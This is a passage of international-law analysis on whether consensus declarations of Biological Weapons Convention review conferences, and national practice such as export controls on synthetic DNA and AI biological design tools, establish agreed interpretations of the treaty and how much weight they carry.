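The call could still have a more limited legal effect. Under Article X, the parties must implement the Convention in a way that avoids hampering economic development and peaceful cooperation in biology, and a state might argue that export controls breach that duty. The International Law Commission's reasoning about the tobacco guidelines suggests that, by calling for controls, the parties implicitly agreed that controls as such are compatible with the Convention. A particular export ban could still go further than Article X allows.

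## Whether consensus shows that all the parties agree

A subsequent agreement needs the agreement of all the parties, but the consensus behind each BWC declaration shows only that no delegation present formally objected. A delegation may keep quiet because it agrees, or because it does not want to be blamed for blocking a document that it otherwise likes. At every review conference, dozens of parties have also been absent.

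### Rule 28 and the meaning of consensus

Rule 28, on decisions, dates from the first review conference in 1980. As the International Law Commission quotes it, the rule requires "every effort" to reach consensus on matters of substance and allows no vote until those efforts "have been exhausted". A vote is possible as a last resort, but the parties avoid it, so in practice any party that attends can block a sentence. In 2022, after Russia refused the draft declaration, the president dropped the text instead of calling a vote.

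This power makes silence at a BWC conference more informative than it would be elsewhere. *A New Lease of Life* (Guthrie, 2007) describes how delegations at the 2006 conference settled several disputes through "consensus by deletion", removing whatever they could not agree on. Every delegation present could at least tolerate the sentences that remained.

A government may tolerate a sentence without agreeing with it, however. Guthrie also noted that negotiations in the final hours usually follow the principle that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed. Iran and the United States were still consulting in the early hours of the last day. Under that kind of pressure, a government might accept a sentence on Article I that it had doubts about in return for wording it wanted on peaceful cooperation under Article X.

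The United Nations Office of Legal Affairs has cautioned that consensus may not mean that all the parties agree on the substance. The International Law Commission relies on this advice in its commentary to Conclusion 11, which says that consensus alone does not establish an agreement under Article 31(3). A conference's rules of procedure determine how it adopts a text, but not whether the text affects the treaty's interpretation. The Commission contrasts consensus with a unanimous vote by all the parties, which may clearly express an agreement. No BWC declaration has been adopted by such a vote.

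An interpreter therefore needs other evidence that the parties agreed, which the conference records sometimes contain. The United Nations final document of 1991 reproduces delegations' proposals in the Committee of the Whole. On 13 September, Chile, Panama, Peru and Venezuela proposed affirming that the Convention covers agents and toxins "deleterious to plants, animals and humans". Two weeks later the conference adopted a sentence to the same effect.

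The same four states also wanted the conference to declare that no military purpose justifies creating agents with altered properties that might make them more useful as weapons. The final declaration states that the Convention covers altered agents, but does not include this stricter rule. The parties evidently agreed on the point about plants and animals. They may have disagreed about the stricter rule, or some may have thought it unnecessary.

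### Whaling in the Antarctic

In 2014, the International Court of Justice had to decide how much weight to give resolutions that some parties had not supported. The 1946 whaling convention allows a government to license its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". Japan relied on this exemption for a programme in the Southern Ocean called JARPA II. Australia sued, and New Zealand intervened. Both argued that the exemption covers lethal research only when non-lethal methods are inadequate.

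Australia based part of its argument on resolutions and guidelines of the International Whaling Commission, a body in which every party to the convention has a member. It said that these texts were subsequent agreements, or subsequent practice that established the parties' agreement. The International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* judgment describes three of them:

- Resolution 1986-2 recommended that governments take into account whether non-lethal techniques could practically achieve the aims of the research. The members adopted it by consensus.
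- Guidelines known as Annex P asked for an assessment of why non-lethal methods would be insufficient. They also had consensus.
- Resolution 1995-9 recommended allowing lethal research only "in exceptional circumstances", for critically important questions that scientists could not answer in another way. It did not have consensus.

Japan disputed the weight of Whaling Commission resolutions that it had not supported. *Separate opinion of Judge Greenwood* records Japan's complaint that many had passed by very narrow majorities and that opponents of all whaling had in effect hijacked the Commission.

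In paragraph 46, the Court said that the Whaling Commission's recommendations are not binding, but "may be relevant" to interpretation if the members adopt them by consensus or a unanimous vote. In paragraph 83, it rejected Australia's argument for two reasons. First, many of the resolutions lacked the support of all the parties, and of Japan in particular, so they could not be subsequent agreements or establish agreement through practice. Second, the texts that did have consensus asked governments to consider non-lethal methods, but did not restrict lethal methods to a last resort.

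The most strongly worded resolution Australia relied on lacked consensus, and the texts that had consensus were too weak to prove its point. BWC delegations face the same trade-off, because the wording they soften to win over the last doubtful government may be what would have settled a legal question.

The resolutions still had some effect. The Court held that the parties had a duty to cooperate with the Whaling Commission and should therefore give "due regard" to its calls for an assessment of non-lethal methods. It ruled against Japan partly because it found little sign that Japan had examined such methods. Hilary Charlesworth, a judge appointed by Australia for the case, wrote separately that resolutions adopted by vote "have some consequence" even though they fall outside Article 31(3).

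The judgment is clear authority that a text is not a subsequent agreement if a party has withheld its support. It is weaker authority that consensus is enough. The Court said only that consensus texts "may be relevant", and it did not need to decide whether the members had truly agreed on them, because the wording would not have helped Australia even if they had.

### Objecting to a consensus, or joining it and disowning the text

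A dispute in 2002 showed that parties can disagree even about whether anyone has objected. The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity were drafting guiding principles on invasive alien species, such as foreign plants or insects that threaten native ones, at a meeting in The Hague that April. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 April 2002* (2002), 176 governments were represented. Australia's Permanent Mission to the United Nations later explained that Australia had objected because it thought some of the wording could increase trade protectionism.

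The International Law Commission recounts that, after several attempts at a compromise had failed, the conference's president proposed adopting the decision and recording Australia's reservations in the meeting's report. Australia's delegate replied that his formal objection stood. The president then declared the decision adopted without a vote, "following established practice". In a footnote to the decision, the conference recorded that one representative had formally objected and did not believe the conference could legitimately adopt a text over such an objection.

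The treaty's secretariat asked the United Nations Legal Counsel for advice. The Counsel replied in June 2002 that a party could join a consensus and still "disassociate itself from the substance or text" of a document, or state that joining did not mean accepting particular parts. The Commission concludes from this that a conference can adopt a decision by consensus even though some parties reject its content.

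The Commission did not decide whether the president had acted properly, because that question concerned the meaning of consensus rather than treaty interpretation. Either way, Australia had not agreed to the guiding principles, so they could not be a subsequent agreement between all the parties. The same reasoning applies to decisions that the parties to the Kyoto Protocol on climate change adopted in Cancún in 2010 over Bolivia's objection.

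The Legal Counsel's advice probably matters more for the BWC than the president's ruling. BWC presidents have not overridden objections in this way, as the events of 2022 show. But a party that did not want to make a whole conference fail could allow a declaration to be adopted and put on record that it did not accept one sentence. The declaration would still stand, but there would be no agreement between all the parties on that sentence, and an interpreter could use it only under Article 32.

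Some statements of position are harder to classify. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste required three-quarters of the parties to accept an amendment before it entered into force, but governments disagreed about whether to count current parties or those at the time of the amendment's adoption. In 2011 the parties decided by consensus to count those at the time of adoption. Japan preferred to count current parties, and asked for the meeting's report to record that it had accepted the other approach "only in this particular instance".

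The International Law Commission treats the Basel decision as a likely subsequent agreement. It notes Japan's statement but does not say how the statement affects that status. Japan seems to have accepted the result but not the method as a general rule. If so, the parties could still have agreed, but Japan's statement limits how far others can extend that agreement.

### The 2021 vote on chemical weapons

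The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention can adopt an interpretation even if some members oppose it, because their conference may decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of those voting. They did so in December 2021. The treaty permits toxic chemicals for law enforcement, including riot control, if the types and quantities are consistent with that purpose. The United States and others feared that governments were using this exemption to conceal weapons work on chemicals that act on the central nervous system, such as the opioid fentanyl.

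Russia had used chemicals of this kind in 2002 to end a siege in a Moscow theatre. The US State Department said 129 hostages died, according to Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*. Doctors can give such drugs safely under controlled conditions, but the scientific advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) found that the safety margin can be very low when the drugs are released as an aerosol. People in one part of a room may inhale far more than people in another, and individuals respond differently to the same dose.

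In the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), the conference decided that such aerosol use "is understood to be inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". This wording directly states what a treaty term covers. It is almost as definite as the trade ministers' phrase "shall be understood to mean" in the clove cigarettes case, and more definite than most sentences in BWC declarations.

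The parties adopted the decision by 85 votes to 10. The organisation had 193 member states, 52 of which had co-sponsored the decision, according to an OPCW announcement (2021). OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Sixth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021) lists 152 parties as participants, so 57 of those at the session voted neither for nor against. The 85 states in favour made up 44 percent of the membership.

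The State Department said that the decision recorded the parties' "shared understanding", but ten of them had voted against it. Under the reasoning in *Whaling in the Antarctic*, it therefore cannot be a subsequent agreement between all the parties. It still has whatever force the Chemical Weapons Convention gives to decisions of its conference, and an interpreter may consider it under Article 32. A BWC review conference has no comparable power to decide questions for the parties, so an understanding it adopted by 85 votes to 10 would have little legal support beyond Article 32.

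### Disagreement among BWC parties

Formal reservations to BWC declarations seem to be rare, probably because a party that dislikes a sentence can have it removed. The 1991 final document, for example, states that the conference adopted it by consensus and mentions no objection. Disagreement is more likely to appear in the debates.

Iran's position on the use of biological weapons is a good example. The parties had declared in 1996 that Article I covers use, but Guthrie reports that the question still took up much of the discussion on the article in 2006. Every state that expressed a view, except Iran, thought the Convention already banned use by implication, because no one can use a weapon without first acquiring it. Iran, which had suffered chemical attacks by another party to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, considered the Protocol's ban on use too weak and wanted to strengthen the ban by amending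 the BWC. The conference nevertheless reaffirmed by consensus that use is effectively a violation of Article I.

Iran could have accepted this reading and still sought an amendment to put it in the treaty's text, where no one could dispute it. A state has less reason to seek an amendment if the treaty already says what it wants, so Iran may instead not have really shared the reading. But the first explanation fits Iran's conduct better, because Iran was negotiating until the final morning and could have blocked the sentence.

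In 2006, some delegations also wanted the new Support Unit to contact parties that had missed the deadline for their annual confidence-building reports. Algeria objected because the reports were not legally binding. Guthrie writes that the distinction "mystified" a number of other states, because the parties had adopted the reporting system by consensus. Algeria was right as a matter of law, however. Consensus may show that the parties accepted a commitment, but they can accept political commitments by consensus as well as legal interpretations.

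### The parties that did not attend

Seventy-eight parties attended the 1991 conference, when the Convention had more than 100. In 2006 there were 155 parties, according to Guthrie, and just over 100 took part. In 2011, 104 of 165 attended. The United Nations final document of the 2022 conference lists 137 participating parties, out of 184 at the time. Between a quarter and two-fifths of the parties missed each of the 2006, 2011 and 2022 conferences.

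These absences matter because the United States commented that the agreement of "just those present" is not enough. If that meant that every party had to attend, no BWC declaration could be a subsequent agreement, including the 1991 declaration that the Commission uses as its example. The opening of that declaration gives the objection some support, because it attributes the text to the states party "which met in Geneva". The question is whether the absent parties accepted it by staying silent.

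Under Conclusion 10, silence can amount to acceptance of a practice "when the circumstances call for some reaction". In an earlier, provisional commentary on this rule, the International Law Commission (2014) explained why its 1966 draft of the Vienna rules referred to the understanding of "the parties" instead of "all the parties". The phrase meant the parties as a whole, but the Commission left out "all" to avoid implying that each party had to take part in a practice, since accepting it was enough.

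In two boundary disputes, international tribunals counted a state's silence against it. In *Temple of Preah Vihear* (1962), the International Court of Justice held that Thailand had accepted a map line placing a temple on Cambodia's side of the border, because Thai officials had received the map decades earlier and had not protested. In the *Beagle Channel* arbitration (1977), the tribunal gave weight to Argentina's failure to react when Chile exercised authority over certain islands, because Chile's acts were public and Argentina knew about them.

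A BWC declaration is also public. Every party may attend the conference, the dates are known well in advance, and the United Nations publishes the declaration. A government that disagreed with a sentence on Article I could write to the other parties or raise the matter at the next conference. A state that has known about an understanding for thirty years and never questioned it would find it hard to argue that it had not accepted that understanding.

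The comparison is limited, however, because Thailand and Argentina each had territory at stake and were dealing with a single neighbour. A small state with no biological weapons and few diplomats in Geneva has much less reason to study a declaration closely, so its silence may show only that it did not notice what the declaration said. In addition, Conclusion 10 deals with silence in response to a practice, whereas a subsequent agreement requires a common act. It is reasonable to extend the rule to parties that missed a conference, but the cases do not clearly establish that it applies to them.

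Silence is therefore the strongest evidence of agreement when an understanding clearly affects what governments may do, later conferences have repeated it, and no party has acted against it. It is weak evidence when an understanding is vague and appears in only one declaration, because absent states had little reason to respond.

### States that joined later

The Convention gained 29 parties between the 2006 and 2022 conferences. One of them, Namibia, attended the preparatory meetings for the 2022 conference as an observer and the conference itself as a party. That conference adopted no declaration, so Namibia has never taken part in adopting one.

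Article 31(3) refers to agreements between "the parties" without saying whether those agreements apply to states that join later. If they did not, each new member could reopen every earlier understanding. Article I might then cover crop diseases for the states that were parties in 1991 but leave the point open for Namibia, which joined later, although the same words bind them all. It makes more sense to treat a new party as joining the Convention with the meaning the existing parties have already given it.

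The Vienna Convention's rule on amendments supports this view by analogy. Under Article 40, a state that joins a treaty after an amendment has entered into force normally becomes a party to the amended text, unless it expresses a different intention. An understanding changes less than an amendment, so it is at least as reasonable to expect a new party to accept it. The Support Unit's compilation also makes the earlier understandings easy to find, and a state that objected to one could say so when it joined.

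The conferences' practice neither confirms nor contradicts this. In 1991 the parties welcomed new members' statements that they did not possess, and had not transferred, any of the items that Article I bans, but did not ask them to endorse the understandings of 1980 and 1986. The parties may have assumed that the understandings already applied, or they may not have considered the question. A later declaration can remove the doubt for a new party that helps to adopt it, but only for the understandings it repeats. For example, the first four declarations after 1986 omitted that year's sentence on synthetic analogues of toxins from their sections on Article I. The case for applying that sentence to states that joined after 1986 therefore depends mainly on their having accepted the Convention as they found it.

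## Subsequent practice as a second route

States can also agree on what a treaty means through the way they apply it, which Article 31(3)(b) calls subsequent practice. The International Law Commission says such practice can have the same legal effect as a subsequent agreement and differs only in how one proves it. Subsequent practice needs no conference or agreed text, which is useful for the Biological Weapons Convention because its last review conference produced no declaration. But an interpreter has to infer the agreement from the separate acts of more than 180 states.

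### What practice has to show

Almost any official conduct can count as subsequent practice, including laws, court judgments, routine decisions by junior officials and statements at conferences. Private conduct does not count unless a state has delegated public authority to those involved. For example, the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal refused to treat settlements by American banks as the practice of the American government.

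The conduct must also be an application of the treaty. Many governments protect people who fall outside the Refugee Convention almost as if they were refugees, but according to the Commission these governments do not see themselves as applying that treaty. Courts differ in how much proof of motive they require. The European Court of Human Rights generally presumes that states legislate with their human rights duties in mind. In a case before the Iran–United States tribunal, Judge Holtzmann objected when the majority relied on an American promise to reimburse Iran for undelivered military equipment, because he thought the United States might simply have been honouring a contract.

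*Kasikili/Sedudu Island* shows how demanding the test can be. The 1890 treaty placed the boundary in the "main channel" of the Chobe River, which divides around the island. Members of the Masubia tribe from the Namibian side had used the island for many years, and Namibia argued that this use was subsequent practice. According to the Commission's summary of paragraph 74 of the judgment, the Court required that the authorities on the Namibian side believed the treaty boundary followed the southern channel, and that the tribe's use of the island was linked to that belief. It also required that the authorities on the other side were "fully aware" of this and accepted it as confirming the boundary.

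The Court found no such link and thought that the neighbouring authorities had merely tolerated the visitors. It placed the boundary in the northern channel by eleven votes to four, which gave the island to Botswana, according to the ICJ's summary of the judgment, *Case concerning Kasikili/Sedudu Island (Botswana v. Namibia)* (1999). The *Dissenting opinion of Vice-President Weeramantry* (1999) put more weight on silence and the absence of protest as signs of assent.

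A BWC party that regulates a new technology therefore cannot establish an agreed meaning by itself, even if it says that the Convention requires the regulation. The other parties must know of this reading and accept it. The Commission allows that an interpreter may sometimes assume this awareness and acceptance for treaties that states carry out through national law, as they do the BWC. However, BWC parties vary greatly in how closely they follow one another's legislation.

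Finally, the parties must not hold conflicting positions. In a 1980 arbitration over German debts, a different view from one agency, the Bank of England, was enough to defeat a claim of tacit understanding. Differences in conduct matter less than differences of opinion, because states may apply a treaty in different ways while agreeing that it leaves them the choice. Courts also vary in how many exceptions they allow. In *Loizidou v. Turkey* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights found "practically universal agreement" despite two possible exceptions. A World Trade Organization panel was stricter in 2006, saying that even if 76 members followed a certain practice, this would show only that "a considerable number" of members took a different approach from the United States.

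Practice that fails these tests can still count as supplementary practice under Article 32. In *Kasikili/Sedudu Island*, the Court considered a 1912 report by Captain Eason, a British officer, which Germany had apparently never seen. The report could not establish an agreement, but the Court said it could support conclusions reached by other means. Supplementary practice can come from a single state and need not be frequent, but the Commission gives it less weight than agreed practice.

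### Repeated declarations, national laws and reports

In each declaration from 2006 to 2016, the parties said that Article I applies to all relevant scientific developments. This repetition could count as subsequent practice, since the Commission includes official statements about a treaty's meaning and says that conference decisions may "give rise to" such practice. But each declaration is also a common act, so it is simpler to treat the series as one agreement that the parties have reaffirmed.

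The classification matters most if the original agreement is in doubt. If some delegations accepted the 2006 sentence only to save the conference, and accepted it again in 2011 for the same reason, the second text has the same weakness as the first. Repetition gives absent and newly joined states further chances to object. It also shows that the parties have not changed their minds, though the Commission warns that "technical or unmindful repetition" may add little. Changes of wording are better evidence of this because delegations have to think about the sentence again, as they did when they added "components" in 1996.

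National laws can show governments acting on a reading of the treaty, which repetition alone does not, and these laws often burden the governments' own industries. Other governments then learn of the laws through reports. The main source is the 1540 Matrix, a set of tables recording what each state has done to implement Security Council Resolution 1540, compiled by the committee that oversees it. The resolution, adopted in 2004, requires all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors such as terrorists. The Commission treats the Matrix as evidence of subsequent practice under the BWC to the extent that it relates to implementing the Convention.

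A government that passed an export law in 2005 may have been carrying out the resolution, the Convention or both, and the Matrix does not always show which. The resolution binds every member of the United Nations, so a state that had never joined the BWC would need much the same law. A statute would be much better evidence if it cited the Convention, or if a minister had presented it to parliament as implementing Article III or IV.

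### The precedent of synthetic nucleic acids

Synthetic nucleic acids are strands of DNA or RNA that companies make to order from a digital sequence. They are the closest precedent for AI design tools, because both are valuable in ordinary research and can help someone make a dangerous agent. Alexanian, Berman and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* that the Convention covers these strands. Their co-authors include Piers Millett, the former Support Unit official whom the Commission cites. He and Tessa Alexanian work at an organisation that offers free software for screening DNA orders, a measure the chapter recommends.

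Most of their argument concerns the wording of Article I and the preamble's stated purpose. They add that the meaning of general terms such as "biological agents" should keep pace with technology, and that international law applies to new technologies unless states exclude them. The 1986 and 1996 declarations support their conclusion because they mention artificially created agents and components.

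Alexanian and colleagues' first example of state practice is export controls. They looked at the places where they knew DNA synthesis companies operate: Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, India, Japan, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. All include nucleic acids in their export control lists. Most use identical wording, which covers genetic elements that code for genes specific to a listed virus, for certain genes of listed bacteria and fungi, or for listed toxins. China and South Africa refer instead to sequences "associated with the pathogenicity" of listed organisms, as do Brazil and the United Arab Emirates.

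Controls within countries are much less uniform. The domestic lists in Australia, China, India, Japan and South Korea do not expressly include synthetic nucleic acids. In Canada, Singapore, Germany and several other European countries, the legal definitions seem broad enough to include them, but the lists do not include them. The table shows the six states identified as having domestic controls on synthetic nucleic acids, with the apparent purpose of each law.

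| State | Domestic control | Apparent purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary | Firms must notify the government if they make, store, use or transfer listed items | Implementing the BWC, which the decree names in its title |
| South Africa | Carriers must declare the transport of listed goods | Non-proliferation of weapons of mass destruction |
| Denmark | Anyone who possesses, makes or transfers listed substances needs a permit | Securing biological substances and delivery systems |
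| United Kingdom | Anyone who keeps or uses listed substances must first notify a minister | Counter-terrorism |
| France | Producers and carriers need permission, which also applies to viral sequences above 800 base pairs | Public health |
| United States | The Select Agents and Toxins List includes nucleic acids that can produce infectious virus or encode listed toxins | Public health and protection against bioterrorism |

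Only Hungary's law refers to the BWC in its title. The others may still implement the Convention, since a counter-terrorism law can carry out a treaty duty without mentioning the treaty. But an interpreter would need evidence beyond the laws themselves to show that the Convention was the reason for passing them.

Alexanian and colleagues introduce this evidence as supplementary practice under Article 32. They do not explain the choice at length, but their figures support it. A 2022 review of Resolution 1540 found that 40 percent of United Nations members, or about 77 states, had export control lists for biological materials. Alexanian and colleagues treat that percentage as an upper limit on the share of BWC parties that control synthetic nucleic acids. In 2006, the trade panel did not think 76 states were enough to establish agreement in an organisation with fewer members than the BWC.

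Whether the practice could meet the stricter standard of Article 31(3)(b) depends on what it is meant to prove. It comes close to showing agreement that a weapon made from synthetic DNA is still a biological weapon. The states with the relevant industry act on that basis, and the authors report no government that denies it. But the practice adds little here, because the review conferences have already said so.

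The practice does not show that parties must control synthetic nucleic acids. The Commission notes that a state may apply a treaty in one way without believing that other ways are unlawful. Australia controls exports of genetic elements but omits them from its domestic list, which suggests that it does not regard both controls as compulsory. The paper calls this kind of disparity unjustified, and may be right on policy grounds, but the disparity is evidence against the parties having agreed to a general duty.

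A duty to screen DNA orders has even less support. The American framework of 2024 applied only to buyers who used federal research money, and Britain issued guidance the same year. New Zealand's bill and the European Union's Biotech Act were still proposals in January 2026. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members include many of the main suppliers, has its own screening protocol, but this is private conduct. Alexanian and colleagues write that no review conference agreement has specifically addressed screening, and they ask the next conference to adopt one that does.

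Statements at BWC meetings also differ in emphasis. In 2012 the parties agreed in a consensus report to support gene synthesis while ensuring that its use remained consistent with the Convention. Iran told a 2015 meeting that new science must "in no way" become a pretext for trade limitations. In a 2018 working paper, the Non-Aligned Movement, which includes Iran, recognised a need to regulate synthetic biology without hampering its development. These positions are compatible if governments agree on what the Convention covers but disagree about how far controls should go, though they are hard to reconcile with an agreed duty to adopt any particular control.

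The practice is more persuasive as evidence of what the Convention permits. Alexanian and colleagues consider a narrow reading of Article I under which any peaceful justification, however small, takes a material outside the ban and leaves governments with a duty to promote access to it. Governments do not follow this reading. They license materials based on the material and the buyer, without waiting for proof of hostile intent. Alexanian and colleagues cite both Article 31(3)(b) and Article 32 here, and their case is stronger because a state that thought such controls unlawful would have had a reason to protest. Iran's warning about trade limits still shows that governments may disagree about particular controls.

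### Practice on AI design tools

Many governments now have AI design tools to consider. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, reports 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. Almost as many were released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. States with no developers have had little occasion to act, so the lack of a law in such a state is weak evidence of how it reads the Convention.

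Export controls are the nearest parallel to the practice on nucleic acids. Entry 2D352 on Australia's list covers software that is designed for DNA synthesis and assembly machines on the same list and can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data. The United States added the same entry in October 2021, following a decision by the Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinate their export controls on chemical and biological items. The entry shows that governments can treat design software as a proliferation concern. But it covers software made for a particular kind of machine, so a protein model that runs on an ordinary computer and produces a sequence file would probably fall outside it.

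*Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026), a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute paper, links export controls on dual-use items to BWC Article III, Resolution 1540 and the Australia Group's lists. It also reports that transfers of controlled biological software and technology have grown. However, the United States adopted entry 2D352 under a 2018 statute on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The entry is therefore reasonable evidence that some governments see such software as relevant to preventing biological weapons, but weaker evidence that they think Article III requires them to control it.

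Export controls also miss many of the tools because they commonly exempt software already public. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that, of 57 leading tools researchers examined in detail, 82.5 percent had at least one open-source component. Of those the researchers classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5 percent were fully open source.

Other government measures more clearly have a legal basis outside the Convention. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced a reporting requirement for powerful AI models, with a lower computing threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. This applied directly to AI design tools, but its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, an American law on industrial supplies for national defence. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most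 capable general-purpose models, including general language models, to assess serious risks, and its preamble mentions biological weapons. The EU adopted it mainly under its power to regulate the internal market. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of AI regulation in Britain, discussed starting with risk assessments and voluntary guidelines for biological tools. Proposals by researchers are not state practice, and if a government later issued voluntary guidelines, that would not show it thought the Convention required them.

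According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), Google DeepMind restricts its protein design system AlphaProteo to selected researchers, but only 3 percent of 375 biological AI tools in one survey had any safeguards. A company's decision to restrict its own model is private conduct, like the settlements by American banks. The rarity of safeguards also makes it harder to claim that governments already agree that the Convention requires them.

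Working papers and statements at BWC meetings could be better evidence of what governments think, because they are about the Convention itself. A paper that only describes AI as a risk would add little. If a state submitted a paper stating that Article I, III or IV applies to design tools, that would be practice by that state, and other parties could respond. Statements about using AI to carry out the Convention are a separate matter. In September 2025, for example, President Trump proposed an AI system to verify compliance with the BWC. Smith and colleagues describe such ideas as largely untested and sometimes contentious. A government can support such a system without taking a position on whether the Convention covers AI models.

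If states never apply a treaty to a technology, their inaction can also become evidence that the treaty does not cover it. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice found that older treaties against poisonous weapons did not ban nuclear arms, partly because the parties had never treated them as doing so. A state could make a similar argument if AI design tools remained in wide use for decades and governments regulated them only on other grounds. The argument would be weak today, because most of these tools are only a few years old and governments are still deciding how to respond.

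## What legal weight an agreed interpretation carries

If a review conference adopts an interpretation of Article I and every party agrees with it, Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention requires anyone interpreting the Biological Weapons Convention to take it "into account". But the phrase leaves open how much weight the interpretation carries if the treaty's wording or purpose supports a different reading.

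### Three meanings of "binding"

Diplomats who argue about whether an understanding is binding may mean different things by "binding". Suppose a state breeds a fungus to destroy an enemy's wheat, although the parties declared in 1991 that Article I covers agents harmful to plants.

- **The understanding binds by itself.** The declaration is a separate source of obligation, so the state breaches both the declaration and the Convention.
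- **The understanding fixes the meaning of a binding article.** The state breaches only Article I, but no interpreter may accept its argument that the article protects people alone.
- **The understanding is one factor among several.** The state breaches Article I if the article, read as a whole, covers crop diseases. The interpreter must weigh the declaration but could in principle reach a different result.

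The International Law Commission treats an agreed interpretation as one factor among several, unless the parties intended it to carry more weight. Conclusion 3 calls subsequent agreements "authentic means of interpretation" because they are objective evidence of how the parties understand the treaty. But the treaty's text is authentic evidence too, and the Commission says in its commentary that an agreement does not necessarily override it. Interpretation is a "single combined operation", with no ranking among the elements of Article 31. The Commission avoided the phrase "authentic interpretation" because lawyers often take it to mean a conclusive interpretation.

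Some scholars think an agreement between all the parties should settle what the treaty means. The parties wrote the treaty and can rewrite it, so it seems odd for a judge to tell them they have misunderstood it. Switzerland's highest court has called the parties the "masters of the treaty". The Commission wrote in 1966 that an agreed interpretation "must be read into the treaty", although it now says this did not make such an interpretation conclusive.

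Humphrey Waldock, the British lawyer who led the Commission's work on the Vienna rules in the 1960s, suggested a middle position, that consistent practice by all the parties would appear to decide a treaty's meaning, at least when they considered the interpretation binding. The Commission's final conclusions of 2018 allow for this. They say that an agreement "may, but need not" be legally binding, whereas the 2014 draft said only that it "need not be legally binding". BWC parties could therefore choose to make an understanding conclusive, but the wording of their declarations gives little sign that they have.

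National courts have differed on whether agreed interpretations bind them. According to the Commission, Germany's Federal Fiscal Court has assumed that such interpretations can have certain binding effects, while courts in New Zealand, Hong Kong and Austria have held that judges need only take them into account. The Commission agrees with the second group. Its conclusions are guidance rather than law, though the UN General Assembly welcomed them in resolution 73/202. In comments published in the United Nations' *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2018), the Czech Republic warned that the role of these means of interpretation "should not be overestimated".

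In a dispute between two BWC parties, the difference between a conclusive interpretation and a weighty one may be small. An interpreter has most reason to depart from an agreed reading when it would harm someone who had no part in the agreement. In *Renco v. Peru* (2016), for example, an American company sued Peru under a trade agreement between Peru and the United States. The tribunal said it had to take into account any subsequent agreement between the two governments, but that it alone decided the proper interpretation. By contrast, two BWC parties in dispute over crop diseases would both have accepted the 1991 understanding. A judge would need a strong reason to reject their shared reading, such as treaty wording that could not have that meaning.

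### The advice on ocean fertilisation

In 2011, lawyers at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), a United Nations agency, had to consider the legal force of an agreed interpretation on ocean fertilisation. This technique adds iron or other nutrients to the sea so that plankton will grow and absorb carbon dioxide. The main treaties on dumping waste at sea, the London Convention of 1972 and its 1996 Protocol, did not mention it. IMO's *Marine geoengineering* describes a 2008 resolution in which the parties stated that ocean fertilisation falls within the scope of both treaties and that states should not allow it except for legitimate scientific research.

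The parties later asked the IMO's lawyers whether adopting an interpretative resolution would require consensus. The lawyers replied that such a resolution could in principle be a subsequent agreement, but that even consensus would not make it binding on all the parties.

The International Law Commission accepts this answer in paragraph 37 of its commentary to Conclusion 11, but corrects the reasoning. The IMO's lawyers had assumed that a subsequent agreement could bind only "as a treaty, or an amendment thereto", which the Commission calls erroneous. It does not explain the error in detail, but the lawyers seem to have thought that an agreement must be a formal treaty to bind. In the Commission's view, states can make a binding agreement on interpretation without any particular form, and even a non-binding agreement has legal effects through the treaty it interprets. Under paragraph 38,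 interpreters should therefore give such a resolution "appropriate weight", but not necessarily treat it as binding.

The parties to the London Protocol went further in 2013 and adopted an amendment. According to the IMO, the amendment will create a legally binding regime once it enters into force, and the earlier resolutions apply until then. The parties could thus use an interpretation immediately while they pursued a slower, more formal rule.

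### What gives an interpretation more weight

Under Conclusion 9, the weight of an agreed interpretation depends partly on how clear and specific it is. In *Chapman v. United Kingdom* (2001), the authorities had refused a Roma woman permission to live in a caravan on her own land. The European Court of Human Rights saw an emerging consensus among European states that they should protect minorities' ways of life, but it was "not persuaded that the consensus is sufficiently concrete" to show what a state should do in a particular situation.

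The BWC parties' 2006 statement that Article I applies to all relevant scientific developments has a similar weakness. It would count heavily against a government that claimed the article covers only the science of 1972, but much less in a dispute over a particular protein design model, because it does not mention such models or explain what would make one unlawful. The 1991 statement on plants and animals is narrower but directly answers the question it addresses.

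An interpretation also carries more weight if it concerns the treaty in dispute. In *Plama v. Bulgaria* (2005), an investor bringing a claim under a treaty between Bulgaria and Cyprus argued that it was entitled to the broader arbitration rights in Bulgaria's other treaties. Bulgaria had granted such rights widely in the 1990s, but it had held unsuccessful talks with Cyprus in 1998 about revising the arbitration terms of their treaty. The tribunal gave more weight to those talks, which suggested that the two governments did not think their treaty already included the broader rights.

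On this reasoning, a statement about biology at a general AI summit would carry less weight in interpreting the BWC than a statement about the BWC itself. The reasoning also creates a risk for governments that want an understanding on AI. If they proposed one and failed to get it, an opponent could argue that the parties did not think the Convention already covered AI design tools. The proposers could reply that they had only wanted to confirm what they already believed, and this reply would be stronger if they had put that belief on record when they made the proposal.

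The Commission also mentions timing. In *Maritime Dispute (Peru v. Chile)* (2014), the International Court of Justice gave more weight to practice close to the date the agreement entered into force. An understanding adopted in 2027 would come 55 years after the BWC opened for signature. But this delay should matter less than it would for a boundary treaty, because BWC Article XII provides for the parties to consider new science at later conferences.

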